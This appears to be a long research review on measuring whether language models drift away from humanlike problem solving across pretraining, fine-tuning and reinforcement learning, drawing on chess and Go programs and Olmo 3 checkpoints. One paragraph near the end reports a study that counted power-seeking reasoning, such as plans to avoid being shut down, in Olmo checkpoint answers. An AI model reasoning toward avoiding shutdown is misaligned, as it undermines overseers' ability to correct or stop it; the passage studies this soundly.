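Monroe and colleagues also used the Maia-3 design in Leela, where it added more than 100 rating points and helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. This is true of the design, but Maia-3 learned from people's games and Leela from self-play, so the result doesn't show that a single network can be both the best player and the best predictor of people. It suggests that the training target affects how humanlike a program's moves are more than the architecture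 does.

Players with the same rating also differ. *Matilda* reports that retraining the original Maia on one person's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points but required at least 5,000 games. A newer method, from *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), starts from similar players and needs about 20 games. Researchers could use predictors like these to compare a checkpoint with individuals as well as with the average player at a given level.

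### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A program's moves show only what it chose. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity across a million training steps. The concepts ranged from simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops, to judgments of king safety. Many came from the formulas that Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions, and the researchers wrote another 116.

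For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they fitted a linear probe to positions from human games. It predicted the concept's value c from the layer's activity z by choosing weights w and a constant b that minimise

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(Σ|w| + |b|).

The penalty λ pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the 16,384 numbers in each layer. The score is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts in new positions. As controls, the researchers fitted probes that used the raw board as input and probes that predicted random numbers instead of concepts.

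Probes for many concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results.

The researchers also tested how the concepts related to AlphaZero's own prediction of who would win. They approximated this prediction by

v ≈ tanh(w·d + b),

where d lists the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps, the fitted weights were close to the piece values that chess teachers give beginners. Material was the first concept to predict AlphaZero's evaluations, as it is among the first that people learn, and king safety and mobility followed.

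Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, noticed a similar order without seeing these results. He examined 100 games between each pair of successive checkpoints. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it had a better grasp of material, while later versions mainly gained a better sense of when attacks on the king would work.

Some concepts became easier to find during training, but after about 100,000 steps, probes on the later layers got worse at predicting Stockfish's score for material imbalance. A falling probe score is ambiguous evidence of drift, because AlphaZero may have begun to value material differently or may have stored the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

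Probes also can't show that the network uses a concept, because they may detect something else that is correlated with it. Like a coding scheme built from human strategies, a list of human concepts can't reveal one that no human has. Some of the probes' errors are informative, though. In all 12 positions where a probe most overestimated White's chances compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, so its evaluation formula doesn't need to account for them, while AlphaZero's network does.

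### Openings that took a different path

AlphaZero's openings developed quite differently from human ones. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each move. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely moves:

| | Entropy | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
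| AlphaZero, after a million steps (three runs) | 2.76 to 3.02 bits | 7 to 8 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| People, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

Human players at first overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares and slowly added alternatives, while AlphaZero started by playing every opening move and dropped most of them. Training still brought the variety of AlphaZero's openings closer to that of modern players. The exact figures for AlphaZero are not very informative, because deliberate randomness in its training games kept weak moves in use.

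In the Ruy Lopez, a classic chess opening, AlphaZero's preferred reply for Black depended on its random starting weights. Black has two main replies, the traditional pawn move and the Berlin defence, which experts long thought slightly worse until Kramnik made it popular. Of four training runs that differed only in those weights, two gave the Berlin about 90% of the probability and two gave the pawn move between 85% and 90%. The researchers see no major difference in quality between the replies. A comparison of a single run with human games from 1980 could therefore have found close agreement or sharp disagreement on this position, depending on the run.

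A program's internal concepts can thus become more humanlike even if its moves don't. This program learned without human examples, so a program can develop concepts that humans also use without training on human data. Some of these concepts, such as the value of a queen, probably arise because they help any player win at chess.

### Players who learn from machines

The human standard has changed as well. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that professional Go players used to learn by reviewing top players' games and discussing them with each other before switching to studying with AI. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 749,190 professional moves and found that after a superhuman program became available, players' moves improved, especially early in the game, and agreed more often with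 the program's suggestions.

Copying may not fully explain why players improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and linked the improvement to new moves.

Changes in how people play can make a program look more humanlike even when the program hasn't changed. Suppose a program matches 49% of professional moves from 2015 and 53% from 2022. Researchers who tested an early checkpoint on the 2015 moves and a late one on the 2022 moves would see a 4-point rise even if training hadn't changed how the program plays. Ratings don't solve this problem because they measure players against each other, so they stay the same if everyone improves equally.

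The remedy is to control for the date of the human games as well as the players' skill. The open-source Go program KataGo has a network that makes this easier. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as trained on human games from all ranks and many periods. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can set it to imitate players of a given rank, or professionals from any year back to 1800. Researchers could use it to compare each checkpoint of a self-play program with the professionals of 1950, 2015 and 2022. If later checkpoints played less like the professionals of 1950 and more like those of 2022, the program would be playing more like people who had studied with Go programs.

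### How far the lessons apply to language models

The biggest difference between these programs and language models is where they start. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero began with random moves, so almost any useful training made them more like people. A language model has already been trained on a huge amount of human text when reinforcement learning begins, so it starts out much more humanlike and could become less so. The increase in human resemblance during self-play is therefore no reason to expect a language model to become more humanlike under reinforcement learning.

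The 2016 version of AlphaGo is a closer precedent for language models because it learned from people first. AlphaGo Master, a later version, also learned from people before using AlphaGo Zero's method of self-play. A move-matching curve from either program's reinforcement learning would be better evidence about language models than the AlphaGo Zero curve.

The training also differs, because AlphaGo Zero's search gave it a target for every move, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually scores only the final answer. In chess and Go, every player chooses from the same legal moves, and often only a few are good. A mathematics problem may have one correct answer but many possible solutions, so a language model has more room to solve it in an unfamiliar way. We therefore can't use the agreement of about 50% in Go to predict how humanlike a language model's solutions will be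 in mathematics.

The finding about weakened engines probably does carry over to language models. An early checkpoint or a small model may fail as often as a 12-year-old without failing in the same way, so researchers shouldn't take low accuracy as a sign that a model resembles a novice. They also shouldn't draw conclusions from a single training run, since the Ruy Lopez result shows that two runs can produce different but equally good methods.

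GPT-3.5's result suggests that researchers could also measure move matching on language model checkpoints. But Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue the written record of a game, and they report that this approach doesn't work with OpenAI's later chat models, such as GPT-4. A chat-trained checkpoint might match fewer human moves only because it is worse at continuing a game record.

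## What else changes between checkpoints

A chat-trained checkpoint that is bad at continuing game records can look less humanlike even if itle plays chess the same way as before. Every measure has this kind of problem because later training also changes how a model reacts to a prompt, how it formats its answer and how much it writes before answering. Developers also tend to change several things at once. Each of these differences can create or hide a gap in measured humanlikeness between a base model and its successors.

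### Prompt format

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout called a chat template, in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's. A base model expects ordinary text. If researchers test each model in the format it knows best, they change the format and the training together. Suppose a base model and its successor get these similarity scores:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
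|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Trained successor | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Comparing each model in its own format gives a gap of 0.12 (0.50 against 0.38). When both models use the same format, the gap is 0.08 in plain text and 0.06 in the chat template, so a third to a half of the original gap came from the difference in format.

Shapira and colleagues ran this crossed design on their repeated games. Base models won 9.7 times as many comparisons as post-trained ones when each model had its usual format, 5.0 times as many when both had plain text, and 5.3 times as many when both had the chat template. Format therefore accounts for some of the imbalance, but base models still won about five comparisons in six without it. (These ratios count wins, so they don't show how much the size of the gap shrank.)

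The template had a similar effect on the Psych-201 transcripts. Binz and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, especially those in the Qwen3 family, predicted people's choices worse with their own template than without it. This may be because the template marks the next words as the assistant's, prompting the model to give its own choice instead of the participant's. Binz and colleagues used plain text for every model in their main results, so the template can't explain the gap they report there.

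Base models may not answer at all unless the prompt makes the form of the answer obvious. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with an unfinished data field that only a decision could complete. When they used looser endings, the total probability base models gave to the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. If a model gives "accept" 0.05 and "reject" 0.03, rescaling them to sum to 1 produces a 62.5% chance of accepting, even though the model put 92% of its probability on other outputs. Loose prompts therefore make base models look worse at predicting people, which would hide drift. The remedy is to use a structured ending and report how much probability the permitted answers receive.

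### Answers that the scorer misses

When models write out their answers, a scoring program has to find the answer in the text. Early checkpoints often don't put it where the program searches. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short reinforcement learning runs mostly improved formatting. Accuracy under a lenient scoring rule rose only after another 2,000 steps, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

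If the scorer misses a base model's correct answers more or less at random, the model seems to fail on problems unrelated to the ones people find hard, which lowers its error consistency and its correlation with human difficulty. When training later fixes the formatting, the model appears to become more humanlike. Scoring the answer wherever it appears removes most of this effect, and people can check a sample of the answers marked wrong.

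Late checkpoints have the opposite problem, because they write more and may reach the length limit. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) limited answers to 4,352 tokens and counted any cut-off answer as wrong. On the harder of two test sets, the limit cut off 13% of the base model's answers and between 26% and 48% of those from models trained by reinforcement learning. If a model writes most on the problems that people find hard, such a limit causes failures on those problems and makes the model's errors look more humanlike than they are. Researchers can raise the limit, or check whether a result holds both when they count all cut-off answers as right and when they count them all as wrong.

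### Answering at once or after a chain of thought

Binz et al. and Shapira et al. both measure the probability of each response without letting the model write anything first. Other measures, such as ARC error patterns, use answers the model gives after a chain of thought. A reasoning model can produce quite different results in the two modes.

Suppose that 60% of people say the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents and the rest say 5 cents. A reasoning model that has to answer at once gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so its average penalty is 0.69. After a chain of thought, it gives "10 cents" a probability of only 0.02, and the penalty rises to about 2.36. The same checkpoint goes from fairly humanlike to very unlike people when it reasons before answering.

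Requiring immediate answers from a reasoning model can bias the results in either direction. On problems where people make tempting mistakes, immediate answers probably understate how much less humanlike the model has become. But answering immediately is unusual for such a model, which could worsen its predictions. Neither of the two large studies compared immediate answers with answers given after reasoning, so we don't know which effect is larger in their results.

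To run a likelihood measure after a chain of thought, a researcher can sample K chains z₁ to z_K and average the probabilities that follow them:

p(response) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(response | question, zₖ).

This is safer than counting sampled answers. If "10 cents" appears in none of 20 samples, its estimated probability is zero, and the penalty is infinite if even one person chooses it. K also has to be the same for every checkpoint, because noise raises the average penalty. If the true probability is 0.5 but half the estimates are 0.3 and half are 0.7, the average penalty is 0.78 instead of 0.69.

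Base models can write chains of thought too, but whether they do may depend on the first two tokens of the response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied those two tokens and let the base model write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B's responses began with a period, two line breaks and "Okay", its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. A similar opening with "Alright" raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%. Length alone didn't explain the gain, because some other openings produced responses twice as long with lower accuracy.

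Reinforcement learning makes these openings more likely by itself. In the researchers' own runs, the probability of the effective opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. They separate the two things that training can change with the identity

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c),

where x is the problem, c the opening and y everything after it. If a base model and its successor use different strategies or write different amounts, the cause may be the first factor, meaning how often the model starts reasoning at all. Giving every checkpoint the same opening isolates the second factor, which is closer to how the model solves the problem once it has started.

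### Several stages under one name

Released "reasoning models" have usually had other training besides reinforcement learning. For example, DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned R1 before its reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning first helps because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward. Some models called reasoning models, such as the smaller ones distilled from R1, learned to reason from supervised examples alone.

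Comparing a base model with the final release measures the combined effect of all the training stages. Suppose a similarity score is 0.50 for the base model, 0.36 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.38 after training on preferences and 0.40 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The release scores 0.10 below the base model, even though both stages after fine-tuning raised the score.

The two largest studies don't show what reinforcement learning does, because neither isolates it from other training. Binz and colleagues grouped models by purpose, not training stage. Shapira and colleagues grouped together all models with training beyond next-token prediction, which typically means supervised fine-tuning followed by training on preferences. Scoring the checkpoint at the end of each stage would separate the effects of the stages.

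Another approach is to apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model. This gives a clean comparison, but the result may not carry over to the usual training sequence, where earlier stages affect what reinforcement learning can do. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions that reasoned forwards, solutions that reasoned backwards, or a mixture of both. The model trained on the mixture at first picked a direction at random, but during reinforcement learning it quickly learned which direction suited each kind of problem. A model that had seen only one direction got better at that one. The same reinforcement learning could therefore make a model more or less humanlike, depending on whose solutions it had already imitated.

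### Training data and training method

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also usually differ in their data, since only reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. If a supervised checkpoint resembles people less than a reinforcement-trained one, the cause could be the method or the unusual style of the text it imitated.

A fairer comparison is to fine-tune the model on its own correct answers, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Chaudhry compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base. Both methods used the same automatic check and the same arithmetic exercises, such as taking a range of numbers, keeping the multiples of 7, tripling them and adding up the results. For fine-tuning, the base model wrote 192 answers to each problem and was then trained to imitate the correct ones. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote new answers at each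 of 300 steps and learned from the incorrect ones as well.

Reinforcement learning led on all three sets of training problems:

| Training problems | Fine-tuning on own correct answers | Reinforcement learning | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| 73 that the base model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

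The base model scored 67.3%, so one round of fine-tuning on its own answers barely changed its accuracy. Three rounds, with the latest model generating new answers for the second and third, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points.

The fine-tuning recipe may have been weaker than necessary. It kept every correct answer, so easy problems dominated. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 answers came from hard problems, where reinforcement learning gained most. Chaudhry notes that other researchers found similar methods nearly as good as reinforcement learning when the researchers drew new answers from the current model at every step. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of problem.

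It measured accuracy, not similarity to people, but its design would suit a study of drift well. Both checkpoints would have learned only from the model's own writing, so imitation of someone else's style couldn't explain a difference between them. The researcher would still need to account for the gap in accuracy, because that gap limits error consistency.

A useful second control would be a sham reward, one that doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Chaudhry trained one model with rewards assigned by coin toss and another with rewards for stating any final answer. The coin-toss model's accuracy fell to 47.7%. The other model's accuracy fell slightly, to 63.7%, when it always chose its most probable token, but rose from the base model's 42.5% to 60.3% when it sampled tokens according to their normal probabilities.

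Training with a random reward sometimes improves a model's score. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a random reward raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 57.5% on 500 mathematics problems, while correct rewards raised it to 71.0%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 32.5% to 26.8% with the random reward. If similarity to people fell as much under a random reward as under a correct one, we wouldn't attribute the fall to rewarding right answers.

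### Base models that have already read reasoning traces

Olmo 3's late pretraining data includes step-by-step traces, which makes its base model a less purely human baseline. Wang and colleagues found that 83% of the synthetic traces begin with "Okay".

To test whether this text causes the base model's reasoning, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage's data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When responses had to begin with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data solved 2.4% of the mathematics problems, while the model trained on the edited data solved 37.2%, almost the same as with "Okay" (38.3%). "Chicken" had taken on the role of "okay" because it appeared in the same places.

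This is strong evidence that late pretraining can teach a base model when to start reasoning at length, but weaker evidence that the model learned how to reason during that stage. "Okay" already helped somewhat before late pretraining, and it still helped after the researchers removed the word from the late data.

A base model trained on many synthetic traces may already be less humanlike, so comparing it with later checkpoints can understate the total drift. The best control is an earlier baseline, from before the developers added the traces. With only the final base model, a researcher can measure how much post-training changed the model but not how far it has moved from human writing overall.

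### Experiments and problems the model has seen

A base model's training data may also include the experiments that researchers use to test it. *Machine Psychology* (2023) warns that many studies use the exact wording of published psychology experiments, so a model may reproduce memorized text instead of responding to the task. This makes the model look more humanlike than it is. If post-training weakens its recall of such text, its score drops, which looks like drift.

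An appendix to *Centaur*, the first version of the study that introduced that model, describes a check for memorised prompts. The method adds up the log-probabilities of a prompt's tokens and fits the curve

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

to the running total after x tokens. A memorised text surprises a model at first and then hardly at all, so the total levels off quickly and B is large. The researchers found no sign of memorisation in any of the Psych-101 experiments.

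This is reassuring about the wording but not about the results, because the check covers each prompt only up to the first human choice. A model trained on a summary of the findings, for example that most people avoid a certain gamble, could predict those choices without having memorised the prompt. The later Psych-201 paper describes no such check, although Binz and colleagues put the test participants' data behind an access gate, which should help keep it out of future training data. Contamination is less likely in experiments with freshly generated problems, and less likely still in experiments run after a model's training data was collected.

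The evidence of memorisation is much stronger for mathematics. Wu and colleagues gave models the beginning of a problem and checked whether they completed the rest word for word:

| Share of the problem shown | Qwen2.5-7B, 2023 AMC problems | Llama-3.1-8B, same problems | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23.9% | 0% | 8.2% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 33.7% | 0% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
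| 80% | 49.4% | 4.8% | 40.2% | 17.8% |

Some completions in the last row may be good guesses, because the end of a problem is often predictable. But reproducing the last 60% of a competition problem word for word is hard to explain without memorisation.

A model may easily solve a problem it has memorised even if people find it hard, which weakens the match between the problems the model fails and those people fail. If further training improves the model's recall of the answer, the match gets worse without any change in the model's method. Researchers should remove any problem whose text a checkpoint can complete when given the beginning, or use problems written after the model was trained.

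Memorisation doesn't explain every odd result, however. Wu and colleagues found no sign that Qwen had memorised a set of puzzles about invented mathematical operations, yet training with a random reward still nearly doubled its accuracy on them, from 27.2% to 53.6%. They argue that the effect depends on how often the model could already solve the task.

### How much reinforcement learning changes

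Even with a perfectly controlled comparison, it is unclear what kind of change to expect. Drift should be limited if reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose its better existing answers more often, but it could go much further if training produces methods that the base model never used.

The most precise evidence that the change is small comes from a token substitution experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Their base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 10.0% of 120 competition problems per attempt, and a copy trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 19.3%. The two models preferred different next tokens at about 4% of positions. Using the trained copy's choice at those positions raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain.

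The opening word, "Alright", recovered 35% of the gain by itself. This is much less than Wang and colleagues' results might suggest, probably because these problems were harder. Most of the other borrowed tokens looked unremarkable, and about three-quarters of those in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording. Copying the more visible habits by rule lowered accuracy, which fell to 6.25% when the base model was forced to write "Wait" whenever that was one of its five most likely next tokens. Counting such words is therefore a poor way to measure what training has changed.

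A small share of tokens can still change a solution greatly, because everything after them depends on them. Answers averaged 6,217 tokens with the borrowed tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model and 6,504 for the trained copy. If few next-token preferences change, we expect measures that average over all the words in a fixed text, such as fit to reading times, to change little even when the model's solutions differ.

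The weights tell a similar story. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's and broke each matrix of differences into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

With only the first part of the weight change added, scaled up to the size of the whole change, the base model was on average about 99% as accurate as the fully trained model. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much, and the first part alone recovered less of their effect.

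The 99% is less impressive than it sounds because it compares total accuracy, not the gain. In Zhang and colleagues' easier test, the base model was already 84% as accurate as its trained copy. A small change in weights also needn't mean a small change in behaviour. Still, the contrast suggests that the supervised stages could cause much of the drift in a typical reasoning model.

Other researchers tested for selection by giving the base model more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* took 29 school problems that a model solved only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model solved 98% of 100 problems within 64 attempts, slightly more than the trained models did.

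Selection makes a testable prediction about drift. In theory, if training rewards correct answers while penalising distance from the base model π₀, the best possible result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(y)/β),

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Every correct solution has the same reward, so its probability grows by the same factor. If two-thirds of the base model's correct solutions use the school method, two-thirds of the trained model's should as well. A researcher could therefore compare the trained model with the base model's correct answers alone. If those are equally humanlike, selection explains the whole change.

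Real training seems to do more than filter out wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B used its effective opening about 4% of the time and was more accurate when it did. By our rough calculation, keeping only correct answers would raise that share to about 5% (0.04 × 87/72), but reinforcement learning raised it to 58%. Training narrows a model's habits as well as removing its mistakes, so it can cause drift even if the model learns no new methods.

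The best evidence that models learn new methods during training comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model on an artificial language with rules for replacing strings of letters, then rewarded it for reducing long strings to the right letter. Because they knew every rule, they could check each step. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the base model needs two steps to reduce "bae" to "a". After long training, the model did it in one. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered ordinary steps by about round 12,500.

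On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model solved many within 16. A model fine-tuned on its own successes improved faster at first but levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. That model also learned a simplification that training had neither demonstrated nor required, and applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

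However, the task strongly encouraged shortcuts, because answers were limited to 256 tokens and the harder problems were those whose step-by-step solution didn't fit. The base model's failures therefore show only that it didn't compress its steps, and it might have reached the answer with more room. R1-Zero had far more room, and its answers grew longer during training. We expect this kind of compression mainly where developers limit or penalise length.

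If long training builds new methods, drift should begin late, and the trained model's solutions should contain steps that the base model almost never writes. Experiments as short as Chaudhry's 300 steps could easily miss this. But methods that are new to the model may still be familiar to people. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare the shortcuts to chunking, in which chess experts learn to treat a familiar group of pieces as a single unit. A checkpoint that combines steps in this way might become less like novices and more like experts.

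## Running the measures on one model's whole training sequence

If new methods appear only late in long training, comparing a base model with its final release can't show when they appeared or which stage produced them. Finding out requires checkpoints from every stage, which at least one developer now releases.

### Which checkpoints are available

The Pythia models, used in much of the work on reading times, are well suited to studying pretraining. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes 154 public intermediate checkpoints, for models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. But the checkpoints end with pretraining, so they can't be used to study the effects of reinforcement learning.

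Olmo 3 has public checkpoints from the whole training sequence. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* explains how to load checkpoints from each stage of base training, and its *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think* does the same for post-training. A separate project, OpenEuroLLM, repeated the supervised fine-tuning, saved more checkpoints along the way and published them as *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints*.

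| Series (7 billion parameters) | Training covered | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Pretraining and two shorter stages on selected material | Many, from all three stages |
| OpenEuroLLM's repeat run | Supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought | 20 |
| Olmo 3 Think | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | One after each of the first two stages, at least 13 during the third, and the final model |
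| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning directly on the base model | Four series: mathematics, code, instruction following and chat |

We would run the measures on both Think and RL-Zero. RL-Zero's mathematics series is the cleaner test of verifiable rewards, because the model gets no other training after the base model. Ettinger and colleagues also removed problems that overlapped with the base model's training data. The Think series is closer to how developers usually make reasoning models, but its reinforcement learning includes some prompts whose answers can't be checked automatically.

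According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Think's supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. If Olmo became less humanlike at this stage, it may have copied drift that reinforcement learning caused in those models.

Researchers could repeat the study on a different base model by using Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists Tülu 3 among the models with a public checkpoint after each stage of post-training.

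### What researchers have tracked so far

The polite-speech study by Murthy and colleagues is the clearest example of a human cognitive model fitted throughout post-training. Besides the three motives, their equation has a number φ for the impression a speaker wants to give, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). For people, φ was between 0.36 and 0.49, depending on the goal the experimenters gave them. Under PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, all four combinations of model and preference data ended near 0.7. Under DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, Qwen ended near 1.

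These models therefore put more weight on seeming informative than people did under any of the goals. It is less clear that training made them differ more from people, because they were already instruction-tuned at the start and, unlike the people, had no set goal.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) use the design closest to the one we have in mind, but to study power-seeking rather than humanlike problem solving. They gave the same 76 prompts to 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer contained power-seeking reasoning, such as a plan to avoid being shut down. The share of such answers was 25% after supervised fine-tuning, 38% after preference training, 46% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and 12% at the end. Testing only the fine-tuned and final models would have shown the fall from 25% to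 12% but missed the rise in between.

The peak at step 200 may be noise. It is only six prompts above the result after preference training, and the neighbouring checkpoints scored 34% and 38%. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at that step. The later fall is better supported, since 13 prompts stopped producing power-seeking answers between fine-tuning and the end, while 3 started. But the researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, whereas Ai2 recommends 32,768, so the limit may have cut off many chains of thought.

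Other measures hardly change. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B on pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The overall bias score was 59.8% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and 59.4% at step 1,200. We would expect so little change in a measure based on fixed text, although this model is also much smaller than Olmo 3 7B. A study of drift should therefore include measures based on solutions the model writes itself.

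Lugoloobi and Russell's probes for the difficulty of competition problems are still the most direct example in problem solving. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a simpler ability, remembering which task belongs to which name after some distracting text, across both pretraining and post-training checkpoints. They didn't compare the model's errors with people's. They also had to drop one Pythia model because some of its supposedly different checkpoints had identical weights, which is a good reason to check a published list for duplicates before planning a study around it.

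### Choosing checkpoints

A model changes fastest early in a stage, so equal spacing wastes checkpoints on the later part. For pretraining, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* used ten checkpoints between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens, each trained on roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as the one before. Very early checkpoints can't solve problems, so our study would need only a few from late pretraining, including one from before the developers added step-by-step traces.

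Reinforcement learning can even start from such an early checkpoint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) started it from 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2's base training, using random rewards. Doing the same with correct rewards would show whether drift depends on the traces.

Post-training also needs dense early checkpoints, since Murthy and colleagues found the largest changes in the first quarter of preference training. OpenEuroLLM's first ten checkpoints all fall within the first 30% of its run. But post-training needs several late checkpoints too, because the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues found took thousands of rounds to spread, though those rounds aren't directly comparable with Olmo's steps. If nothing has changed by the end of the public series, researchers can train for longer. The Technical University of Darmstadt has already done this with the 7B Think model, adding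 another pass through the same reinforcement learning data to make *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*.

### New problems and new human data

The problems should be unpublished and hard enough that the final model still fails some of them. Many standard tests are too easy. Ai2 reports that the 7B Think model scored 94.4% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, after fine-tuning and 95.1% at the end. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, it went from 57.9% to 66.5%, so there are plenty of mistakes to compare and accuracy stays fairly steady during the stages of most interest.

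Logic-grid puzzles would also suit the study because a program can generate new ones of any size, people can solve many of them without special knowledge, and each has a single answer that is easy to check. Because the model's weights are public, researchers can test it on their own computers without sending the puzzles to a company.

If 50 people attempt each of 1,000 puzzles and each person does 40, the study needs 1,250 people, fewer than the 1,729 who took part in H-ARC. The standard error of each puzzle's success rate would be at most about 7 percentage points. Some participants should repeat puzzles later, to show how consistent their mistakes are, and some should think aloud. All of them should also make a set of choices between lotteries, because if different people provided the data for each measure, the measures might disagree only because the people differed.

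The sample should include both beginners and experienced puzzle solvers, so that growing expertise doesn't count as drift. Every checkpoint needs the same prompts and a generous length limit.

### Several runs, and checkpoints that depend on each other

One training run shows what happened to one model, and another run with a different random seed might end up with different methods, as separate AlphaZero runs did in the Ruy Lopez. The seed changes things like the order of the data and the answers the model samples. The public Olmo checkpoints can't show how much runs vary, so researchers would have to repeat at least the reinforcement learning.

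This is feasible at 7 billion parameters, where *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* re-ran OLMo 2's post-training with Ai2's own scripts. It is expensive at 32 billion. Ettinger and colleagues extended one reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The number of runs limits how strong the evidence can be. If training had no consistent effect, five runs would all move in a predicted direction one time in 32, so Leutenegger could not get a p-value below 0.031 from five seeds, however large the effect. If a move in either direction counts, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625, and getting below the usual threshold of 0.05 takes six runs.

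More checkpoints can't replace more runs, because each checkpoint is nearly the same model as the one before. Suppose the correlation between scores is 0.8 for neighbouring checkpoints and 0.64 for checkpoints two apart, and keeps falling by the same factor with each further step. Then 16 checkpoints give about as much information about the average score as two or three independent ones would.

Some published tests don't account for this. Ravulapalli and Chadha report p = 0.0004 for a steady rise across seven checkpoints, based on how rarely seven numbers in random order would happen to be in perfect order. But a score that drifts at random during training will be in perfect order more often than that. Alparslan and colleagues likewise fitted an ordinary regression to their checkpoint averages and placed its turning point at step 200, where the score was highest. Choosing the turning point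 after seeing the data makes a change of direction look more certain than it is.

A better model for one stage of training is

score(r, t) = α + βt + a_r + b_r t + e(r, t),

where r is the run and t is progress through the stage, from 0 to 1. The average run starts at α and changes by β over the stage, so a negative β means drift. The terms a_r and b_r let each run have its own start and slope, and the errors e are correlated between nearby checkpoints. We would fit each stage separately, because a step of fine-tuning and a step of reinforcement learning are quite different amounts of training.

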